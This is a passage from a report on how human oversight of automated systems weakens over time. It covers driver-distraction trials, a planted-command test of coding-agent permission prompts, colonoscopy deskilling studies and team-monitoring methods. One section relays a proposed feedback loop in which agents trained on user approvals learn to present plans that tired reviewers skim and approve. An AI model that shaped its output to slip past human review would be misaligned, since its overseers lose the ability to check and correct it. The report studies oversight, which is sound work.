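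The same fall from 17 to 5 percent is too small to act on in the first row but well over the threshold in the other two. The last row assumes all ten dangerous requests are among the riskiest 5 percent, so it holds only if someone can sort requests by risk.

Harm is the hardest number to estimate, because rare disasters can account for most of the average. If one missed request in 1,000 costs $10 million, those losses alone add $10,000 to the average harm. At a catch rate of 5 percent, such a loss would occur about once every nine years on average, so a company relying on its own records would probably underestimate the harm. A company that could not survive the loss should also act sooner than the formula indicates. Good backups lower the harm and raise the threshold, but they can't undo a password leak.

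### Drivers who stop watching the road

In partially automated driving, the outcome that matters, a crash, is easy to define. The system steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road, ready to take over. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent people such cars for about a month and filmed them driving.

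IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) describes the first trial, in which ten volunteers drove a Volvo S90 with a system called Pilot Assist. IIHS later found errors in the video coding and recalculated the results. In the corrected results, drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Pilot Assist as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel.

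*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed these drivers as group A and added two more groups, for a total of 29 people. The table gives the share of highway driving time that drivers spent using a phone, eating, grooming or doing something else that needed their eyes and hands.

| Group | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 |
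|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% |
| C (9 drivers) | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% |

In groups A and B, distraction with Pilot Assist more than tripled, although the increase in group A was not statistically significant. Group C hardly changed, but its drivers were the most distracted, for about a third of their time with the system, so a researcher looking only for change would miss them. They may have adapted within the first few days, which a two-week average would not show, or they may have been different from the start. Volvo's software changed between the groups, the researchers recruited group C by highway mileage, and group C's training put more emphasis on the system's benefits.

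The large ratios for hands-off driving come from very little driving. With Pilot Assist on, the share of time that group A drove with both hands off the wheel rose from 0.5 to 6.2 percent. But these ten drivers used Pilot Assist for only about an hour in total during the last two weeks, so 6.2 percent amounts to less than four minutes. Reagan and colleagues estimate that the odds increased by a factor of 9.6 (95 percent interval 2.7 to 33). They report a factor of 17 only for the comparison between Pilot Assist and manual driving. Group B's drivers almost never took both hands off the wheel.

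A trial of Tesla's Autopilot shows how a safety metric can improve while drivers' attention gets worse. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), 14 people who had never used partial automation drove just over 12,000 miles with it. The car reminded them to keep their hands on the wheel and escalated its warnings if they did not respond. From the first week to the fourth, initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26 percent and escalations fell by 64 percent. Video showed that the drivers looked away and took both hands off the wheel more often around the reminders, because they had learned how quickly they had to nudge the wheel. Counting only escalations would therefore give the false impression that they had become more attentive. However, the whole trial had only 72 escalations, and one driver caused 12 of the 16 that ended with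 the car locking the driver out of Autopilot, so one person's habits could account for part of the fall.

Neither trial can show whether these habits cause crashes, because too few crashes happen in a few thousand miles. Crash records cover many more cars, but the cars being compared can differ in other ways. *Convenience or safety system?*, an IIHS study, compared Nissan Rogues that had partial automation with Rogues that had only automatic emergency braking. The cars with partial automation had 26 percent fewer rear-end crashes per mile on highways. On roads with speed limits of 35 miles an hour or less, where drivers would seldom switch the system on, they had 43 percent fewer. Something else about the cars must therefore explain at least part of the gap. The cars with partial automation generally had better headlights, for example. IIHS (2024) concludes that partial automation is a convenience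 feature rather than a safety technology.

These records don't indicate that the equipped Rogues crashed more, but those cars' other advantages could hide some harm from distraction. The records also compare one car with another rather than a driver's first month with her twelfth, and they don't show whether the system was on at the time of a crash. IIHS notes that investigators have blamed disengaged drivers in every fatal partial-automation crash investigation that it knows of. Because those investigations start from crashes, they can't show how often a driver looks away and nothing happens, a weakness they share with Snook's study of the helicopters.

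### Anthropic's planted command

When real failures are too rare to count, researchers can plant them. In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest such test of people who supervise coding agents, in the article announcing Claude Code's new permission default.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage because only the text of the prompt had changed.

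Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of ordinary permission prompts. On its own, this rate is weak evidence of carelessness, since most commands are safe and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. It would also barely change if users caught fewer dangerous commands. In the company with ten dangerous requests in 100,000, a fall in the catch rate from 17 to 5 percent would add one or two approvals a month, too few to show up on any dashboard. The 3 percent rejection rate is still useful for judging the test results. Someone who rejected 3 percent of all prompts at random would block 3 percent of dangerous commands, so a catch rate of 5 percent is hardly better than not reading at all. The comparison is rough, because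 the 3 percent comes from real users and Anthropic does not report how often the testers rejected safe commands.

When Claude presents a plan for approval, on the other hand, users reject it 39 percent of the time. This suggests people still exercise some judgement. A plan is longer, appears less often and concerns what users want, so they have more reason to read it. But rejecting a plan because it misses the point of the task is a different skill from noticing that one of its steps deletes the backups. To find out whether plan review protects against danger, researchers would have to plant dangerous steps in plans too.

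The testers were probably less careful than developers at work, because they weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which probably made them more careful. Because Anthropic used the result to argue for its new default, other researchers should repeat the test before anyone relies on the exact figure.

The fall from 17 to 5 percent needs more caution than the overall result. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reach later prompts may differ from those who don't. Suppose 70 percent of testers read slowly and catch 22 percent of dangerous commands, while 30 percent click through quickly and catch 5 percent. If only the quick testers ever reach 50 prompts, the catch rate is about 17 percent early on and 5 percent later, although nobody's attention has changed.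 Habituation is still a likely explanation, given how many prompts the testers had just seen. To test for habituation, researchers could give everyone 60 prompts and choose at random whether the dangerous command comes fifth or fifty-fifth.

Even if the whole decline is real, it accounts for a small part of the failures. Testers missed about 83 percent of the dangerous commands before fatigue or habit had much time to develop. If a company kept everyone as alert as they were at the start of a session, most dangerous commands would still get through.

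### How many planted tests a team needs

A company that wants to run its own test can estimate the number of planted commands with a standard formula. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, it needs in each period:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the catch rates in the two periods, and 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values for the chosen significance level and power. If the catch rate falls from 17 to 5 percent, n is 7.84 × 0.1886 / 0.0144, or about 103.

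| Fall in catch rate | Planted tests in each period |
|---|---|
| 90% to 70% | about 60 |
| 17% to 5% | about 100 |
| 90% to 80% | about 200 |
| 17% to 10% | about 370 |
| 17% to 13.25% | about 1,430 |

The last row is for a fall of 3.75 points, the smallest that was worth acting on when a missed request cost $20,000. A small team could not run as many tests as that row requires.

Testing one person is even harder. Suppose a developer gets 100 requests a week and one of them is a planted test. She would need two years to complete the 103 tests for the first period and another two for the second, and by then the agent and her job would have changed. Testing her more often would make her more watchful, because dangerous commands naturally occur once in 10,000 requests, and one planted test per 100 already makes her see them 100 times as often.

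Twenty developers, each tested once a week, would produce 100 results in five weeks. These would describe the team's average but could miss one person who has stopped reading. The formula also assumes that the tests are independent, so a team in which a few people cause most of the misses needs more tests. The planted commands should be equally hard in both periods. One way to ensure this is to split them into two sets and have half the team start with each.

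A few tests are enough to show that someone's checking is poor, even if they can't show that it has got worse. If the developer misses ten planted commands out of ten, the 95 percent interval for her catch rate runs from 0 to about 31 percent. Her manager could stop relying on her approvals without knowing whether she was ever better.

### Switching the system off

The best-known test of whether people lose skill while working with AI comes from colonoscopy. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel through a camera and removes adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

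*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was on, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

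| | Without AI, before | Without AI, after | With AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 percent interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed almost the same, at 0.062 and 0.063 per examination. That is only mildly reassuring, because the interval includes changes of nearly half in either direction.

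The main weakness is that the patients and the workload changed at the same time as the centres introduced AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers did not know why more than a third of the patients without AI assistance were examined, so they could not fully adjust for the change in patients. They also had no data on how long doctors spent looking. Busier doctors may have looked for less time, just as reviewers with a longer queue may spend less time on each pull request.

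The last column of the table also gives some reason for doubt. A meta-analysis of randomised trials cited by Budzyń and colleagues found that AI raises detection by 8.1 percentage points. Yet doctors in these centres found adenomas in a smaller share of patients with the AI than they had without it a few months earlier, though the difference was not significant. If exposure had damaged only their unaided performance, the assisted rate should have been higher than the earlier unaided rate. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the trials exaggerate the benefit of AI, because doctors in those trials had also got used to the AI and did worse without it. But the second group of patients may also have had fewer adenomas.

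Much of the decline came from a few people. The five female doctors' rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Rates also fell most at the centres where they had started high. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

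*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, identified this as the only direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI, but noted that seasonal variation or other trends might explain it. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

Letters to the journal mostly discussed what the fall would mean if it were real. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) called the fall skill reallocation. They argued that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and can give more attention to others, such as exposing hidden parts of the bowel. They considered this unsafe only if hospitals fail to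 preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is off or wrong. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov were more worried, noting that some AI systems do not improve the detection of serrated lesions, another kind of growth that can lead to cancer, so doctors who wait for the AI's markings may miss them. The Polish study did not count these lesions. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors agreed that the loss might be larger if serrated lesions were included, and described their study as a source of hypotheses rather than firm conclusions.

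A Norwegian trial has since tested what happens after doctors stop using the AI completely. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. It counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

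| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate without AI changed significantly, but the trial had less power than planned. Its sample-size calculation gave 688 examinations per phase to detect a rise from 30 to 35 percent, whereas the formula in the previous section gives about 1,370. With 688, the chance of detecting that rise is only about one in two. The experienced group was larger than planned, with more than 1,000 examinations in each phase, and a simple 95 percent interval for its change runs from a fall of 4.9 points to a rise of 2.7. That counts against a lasting six-point loss among these doctors, although polyps of this size are not the same measure as adenomas. In the inexperienced group, ordinary learning over more than a year could have hidden some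 loss.

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The Polish design is therefore more useful to a hospital preparing for a temporary AI failure, and the Norwegian design to one considering cancelling its AI contract. The AI also gave no measurable benefit to the experienced Norwegian doctors. They may never have relied on it, in which case stopping would have affected them little.

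### Degraded oversight or efficient oversight?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing an AI system gradually weakens the abilities that oversight requires. They apply Bainbridge's argument about fading skills to AI agents and combine it with habituation to approval prompts. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents may learn to present plans that are easy to skim.

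One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent acts and requires someone to keep track of a plan as it unfolds. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The reply makes adaptation look harder, but it does not show that people fail to adapt. Some of the paper's evidence comes from users' own accounts and brain recordings of people writing essays, and nobody has yet tested the feedback loop as a whole.

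In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes more direct evidence from his own experiments. Systems that gave direct answers led people to rely on them more over time. When the systems later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on them were worse at spotting even obvious errors. The article gives no figures, so readers cannot judge the size of the effect.

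Others see less checking as a sensible use of attention. Van de Sande and colleagues interpret the colonoscopy result this way, and Anthropic interprets the rise in both auto-approval and interruptions among experienced users the same way. A developer with good tests and a complete version history can undo most mistakes within minutes, so reading every command may take her more time than it saves, as in the first row of the cost table.

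The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. Mitchell and colleagues themselves recommend reviewing related actions in batches, leaving routine checks to software and saving human attention for decisions that need it. They would probably not object if a developer stopped reading requests to run a spell checker. The disagreement is about whether people who check less still catch the few failures that nobody can undo, and some measurements could settle it:

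| Measurement | Result that favours degraded oversight | Result that favours efficient oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Planted commands, some reversible and some not | People miss more of both kinds over time | People miss more of the reversible kind only |
| A planted failure while the agent works unattended | Users take longer to step in after months of use | Users step in at least as quickly |
| Damage that remains after repairs, per 1,000 tasks | It rises | It stays level or falls |
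| Work without the system | People do worse, and practice restores the skill slowly or not at all | People do as well as before, or recover after brief practice |

Approval rates and reading times are missing from the table because both sides expect the first to rise and the second to fall.

On present evidence, the efficient view is weakest where people approve actions one at a time. Anthropic's testers saw a clearly dangerous command, and most approved it. But most testers also missed the command early in the session, so the result is better evidence that oversight is poor than that it degrades. Both sides can also be right about the same team. In the drone experiments, crews got better over the missions at overcoming failed displays but worse at overcoming a malfunctioning pilot.

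A large company could make the measurement in the table's first row. It could give each developer a single planted command, choosing at random whether the command is reversible and whether it appears in the developer's first or sixth month with the agent. If the catch rate fell from 17 to 5 percent for reversible commands and stayed at 17 percent for irreversible ones, the company would need about 260 developers in each of the four groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. That is about 1,030 developers in all, slightly fewer than the number of people Anthropic tested.

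## Can consequential change be detected while the team is working?

A trial that tests developers in their first and sixth months with an agent takes at least half a year to produce results. A company would rather know while it can still prevent the damage, and a crew that has just lost a display needs help within minutes. *Prospects for Augmenting Team Interactions with Real-Time Coordination-Based Measures in Human-Autonomy Teams* (Travis Wiltshire and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring coordination as the team works and giving the team feedback that helps it correct itself. In a drone crew, for example, software might detect that messages have become irregular and prompt the navigator to ask who still has the missing reading.

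Zhecheva, Groen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Review on unobtrusive estimation of team processes underlying team situation awareness* that people forget details if researchers question them after a task, but stopping the task to question them may change their awareness of the situation. Sensors and logs can instead record heart rate, speech and key presses without interrupting anyone.

Gorman and colleagues give an encouraging example from a surgical simulation. When a fire broke out in the operating room after about 1,000 seconds, the determinism of the team's turn-taking (how much the order of speakers repeated) dropped. But the team could notice a fire without software, and a live monitor would be more valuable if it detected trouble that nobody had noticed. A single example also can't show how often determinism drops when nothing is wrong.

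### Two crews in a spaceship game

Van Eijndhoven and colleagues set out a procedure in four steps:

1. Choose a low-level variable, such as heart rate, and a high-level one, such as how the team adapts to a problem.
2. Trace both over time.
3. Locate changes in the low-level variable and mark important events.
4. Put everything on one timeline and examine it together.

They demonstrated it on two of the 47 four-person teams that had played their spaceship game. In the third level, the experimenter disabled one player's controls and blamed a technical fault. The team had to finish with three active players, although all four could still talk. The researchers used video to mark when the team was assessing the situation, making a plan, carrying it out or learning from it.

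The determinism of the players' heart rates ranged from 0.65 to 1 in the team that failed the level and from 0.18 to 0.96 in the team that completed it. Van Eijndhoven and colleagues suggest that the successful team may have been more flexible. In both teams, the heart-rate pattern changed before every successful attempt to hit two buttons at once.

The results for waves of enemies would be harder to use in a live monitor. The failing team's pattern changed several times after each of the first two waves, which it beat, and once after the third, which it lost. But the successful team's pattern also changed only once in 70 percent of the waves it beat quickly, and not at all in the other 30 percent. A monitor that warned of too few changes would have interrupted the successful team repeatedly. The researchers explain that this team had already divided up the tasks and had less need to reorganise.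 That is plausible, but it means a supervisor would have to know the team's plan to interpret the signal.

Some changes would also precede events by chance. If prediction errors were normally distributed, the researchers' threshold of two standard deviations would mark about 5 percent of the one-second steps, or nearly three a minute, however well the team was doing. To rule out chance, researchers would also need to count the changes that no event followed. A live system would need a different threshold, because this one requires data from the whole session.

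Data from the two teams show that researchers can carry out the procedure and suggest predictions to test in a larger study, such as that coordination changes before a team moves to a new phase of adaptation. They can't show that a wide range of determinism helps a team adapt. Any two teams will differ on almost any measure, and the successful one would have an even chance of having the wider range even if the range had no effect. There was also little choice of teams, since only one of the six that completed the level with disabled controls had usable data. Van Eijndhoven and colleagues say they did not intend the findings as broader conclusions.

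Human-autonomy teams pose a more basic problem because an agent has no heart rate. A developer who works alone with an agent has no human teammate to synchronise with. In a larger team, heart-rate data would cover only the people and could miss a change in how they treat the agent. Researchers would therefore have to add data on the agent's actions, as the drone studies did with vehicle and control data.

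The normal range of coordination may also differ between human-autonomy teams and all-human teams. Drone crews coordinated more rigidly with a software pilot than with a human one, so a threshold set on all-human teams might flag a human-autonomy team as rigid from the first day.

### Many alarms and few breakdowns

The same project has tested detectors on coordination breakdowns, short periods when a team can't function effectively. For *A Computational Approach to Examining Team Coordination Breakdowns During Crisis Situations* (2023), researchers identified breakdowns by hand from recordings of the game, then looked for abrupt changes in how the players' heart and skin-conductance signals varied together. Their methods found up to 96 percent of the breakdowns. But van Eijndhoven, Wiltshire and colleagues (2022) report in *Features and forecasts* that precision, the share of alarms that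 are real, was below 30 percent.

A detector that finds 96 percent of breakdowns at 29 percent precision would raise about 33 alarms in a session with ten breakdowns, and more than 20 of them would be false. Actual performance may have been worse, because the best detection rate and the best precision may come from different versions of the detector. *Features and forecasts* describes plans to look for features that would distinguish real breakdowns more precisely. Van Eijndhoven's 2025 dissertation, *A breakdown of breakdowns*, still concluded that live team support needed further research.

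*Multi-level Team Coordination Dynamics during Simulation-Based Medical Team Training* (Van Eijndhoven, Wiltshire and colleagues, 2024) suggests why the alarms are so imprecise. The study recorded 14 obstetrics teams in a hospital as they dealt with simulated emergencies. Two coders annotated each second for visible coordination, such as giving instructions or asking for information. These annotations explained only 0.4 percent of the variation in the determinism of the teams' arm movements. Differences between the teams explained about 30 times as much, bringing the total to 13 percent. A detector with one threshold for every team would therefore mostly distinguish teams that move differently, rather than detect changes in coordination.

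The signals also depend on the task. Zhecheva and colleagues reviewed 52 studies of all-human teams and concluded that no single measure captures coordination. In a puzzle task, heart rates were more synchronised in real teams than in artificial teams made by combining people from different teams, but only when teammates had the same role. In a construction task, the artificial teams were more synchronised. In medical training, two ways of calculating heart-rate variability gave opposite results for the same teams. Zhecheva and colleagues recommend analysing the task first, and they consider task actions such as key presses a promising source of data that researchers often overlook. Studies of coding agents could use this kind of data because users leave detailed logs.

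### When harmful change is rare

A stressful game produces many breakdowns, while a team's oversight probably takes a harmful turn much less often. If this happens in 1 percent of weeks, 1,000 weeks contain 10 harmful shifts. A detector that catches 80 percent of them raises 8 real alarms. If it also falsely flags 5 percent of the other 990 weeks, it raises 49.5 false ones:

Share of alarms that are real = 8 / (8 + 49.5) = 14%

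| Weeks with a harmful shift | Harmful shifts caught | Other weeks falsely flagged | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 5% | 14% |
| 1% | 100% | 5% | 17% |
| 1% | 80% | 1% | 45% |
| 10% | 80% | 5% | 64% |

Reducing false flags to 1 percent would make an alarm three times as likely to be correct, whereas catching every harmful shift would barely raise that likelihood. The last row also shows why a detector can perform well in a trial with many staged failures and then perform poorly in ordinary work.

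An alarm that is right one time in seven may still be useful. The probability of a harmful shift rises from 1 to 14 percent after an alarm and falls to 0.2 percent after a week without one. A company with 100 teams would get about six alarms a week, five of them false. It could quickly check all six teams, but it could not retrain six teams every week. Managers who receive the alarms may also habituate to them, as developers do to approval requests.

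### When people know what is being measured

The Tesla drivers who learned how quickly they had to nudge the wheel had adapted to a monitor, and office workers could do the same. A developer who knows that her company flags approvals made in under two seconds can wait two seconds and approve without reading. A reviewer whose approval rate is rising can lower it by rejecting a few good changes, without catching any more faults. It is an open question whether teams would adapt to a measure as obscure as heart-rate determinism, since few people could change it on purpose.

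There is some evidence that feedback can change a team's behaviour, as it is meant to. *Improving team coordination in primary-care settings via multifaceted team-based feedback* describes a non-randomised controlled trial in which medical teams received feedback and reflected on it. It concludes that such feedback can improve how teams work if they get enough of it and follow the programme. But feedback also makes a team's old baseline out of date, and a better score may reflect better teamwork or only more attention to the score. To help tell these apart, a company can keep at least one measure off the dashboard, such as the damage that remains after repairs. It could also delay the feedback for some randomly chosen teams and compare them with the rest.

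Physiological monitoring intrudes on privacy more than logging does. Zhecheva and colleagues interpret synchronised skin conductance as a sign of shared tension, arousal or stress, which employees may not want their manager to see. Such monitoring may also be illegal in the EU. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the AI Act has prohibited emotion recognition in the workplace since 2 February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act makes an exception for medical or safety reasons. A system that only calculates how regular a team's heart rates are might fall outside the ban, but one that reports that the team is stressed is more likely to be covered.

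### A monitoring sequence

A company could combine the methods in this field into a sequence in which each step checks the one before. Some parts of this sequence have evidence behind them, but the sequence as a whole is a proposal.

| Step | What the company does | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Records each team's normal variation after it has learned the system | Standard practice in factories |
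| Several measures | Tracks reading time, interruptions and damage, among others | Researchers have used such measures, mostly one at a time |
| Alarm | Runs a cumulative-sum chart on each measure | Error rates known for independent data, not for harmful changes in oversight |
| Planted test | Gives the flagged team known dangerous requests | Anthropic tested over 1,000 people, but not in response to alarms |
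| Review of cases | Has experts re-examine a sample of approvals | Proposal |
| Response | Changes the workload, the reviewers or what needs approval | Mostly proposals |

Requiring several measures to agree can greatly reduce false alarms. If the company had three independent measures, each as good as the detector above, and acted only when at least two flagged the same week, it would catch 90 percent of harmful shifts and falsely flag 0.7 percent of other weeks, so 56 percent of alarms would be real. In practice, the measures are not independent. A new permission default could shift reading times and interruptions on the same day, so the first thing to check after an alarm is whether the software or the task has changed.

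The planted test comes next because it directly measures whether people still catch failures. For example, a team might get a test with ten dangerous commands after an alarm from the single detector, whose alarms are real 14 percent of the time. If a healthy team catches 80 percent of the commands and an impaired one 40 percent, a team that catches five or fewer has about an 80 percent chance of being impaired. But if the catch rates are 17 and 5 percent, as they were for Anthropic's testers early and late in their sessions, even a team that misses all ten has only a 38 percent chance of having got worse, though its checking is clearly poor either way.

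Yu and colleagues recommend three measures for the last two steps but tested none of them. The first is a streak audit, in which a second person inspects a reviewer's work after a long run of approvals. This suits code review, where only 37 percent of reviews in the later period were approvals. If decisions were independent, any given ten reviews would all be approvals about once in 20,000 times, so such a run would be worth checking. The audit is poorly suited to permission prompts because long runs of approvals are normal there.

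The second recommendation is to rotate reviewers so that no one reviews too large a share of the agents' code. If reviewers habituate, rotation gives them a break, but newcomers know less about the agents and the project. Rotation also leaves less data on each person, which makes individual change harder to detect. A company that rotates reviewers at random could at least use their breaks to test for habituation.

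The third is a dashboard that shows reviewers their approval rate alongside defects later found in the code. The defect data matter because the approval rate alone would encourage reviewers to reject good code. But defects take months to appear, so the dashboard can't warn anyone quickly.

The response to an alarm should depend on its cause. If the queue has doubled, reducing the number of requests would help more than telling people to be vigilant. While the company investigates, it can require a second approval for irreversible actions. This adds little work if such actions are rare, and it limits the damage if the alarm is real.

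### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to disregard the system's output, stop the system, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Under Article 26, the organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must monitor how the system operates. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime and to check that it still complies with the Act's requirements.

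None of these articles, as adopted, explicitly requires anyone to track changes in the overseers' behaviour. Article 72 arguably implies this, since a system must continue to meet requirements that include effective oversight. But the wording better fits the view that there is no such duty, because Article 14's oversight requirement is about design. A system with a clear display and a stop button could meet it even if its user never looked at either.

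The competence requirement may be the stronger basis for tracking people. A doctor who can no longer find adenomas without the AI may lack the competence to oversee it, and an employer would need to test the doctor repeatedly to find out. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that the 2026 amendments kept this requirement. The amendments also let providers write their monitoring plans without following a European Commission template.

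Those amendments, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the main duties. According to Legal 500, the rules that include Articles 14 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, which would include many systems for colonoscopy. Neither category includes an ordinary coding agent. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

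The date for post-market monitoring is less clear. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high risk AI systems* gives 2 August 2026 for providers of AI in some regulated products. Article 72 is not in the postponed sections, but they do contain the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so the monitoring duty probably has little practical effect before the later dates.

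A company that monitors its overseers may create a new high-risk system under the EU AI Act. Mondaq lists employee monitoring and performance evaluation among the high-risk uses. A simple control chart probably doesn't count as AI under the Act, but a model that scores how carefully each reviewer reads could itself need human oversight from December 2027.
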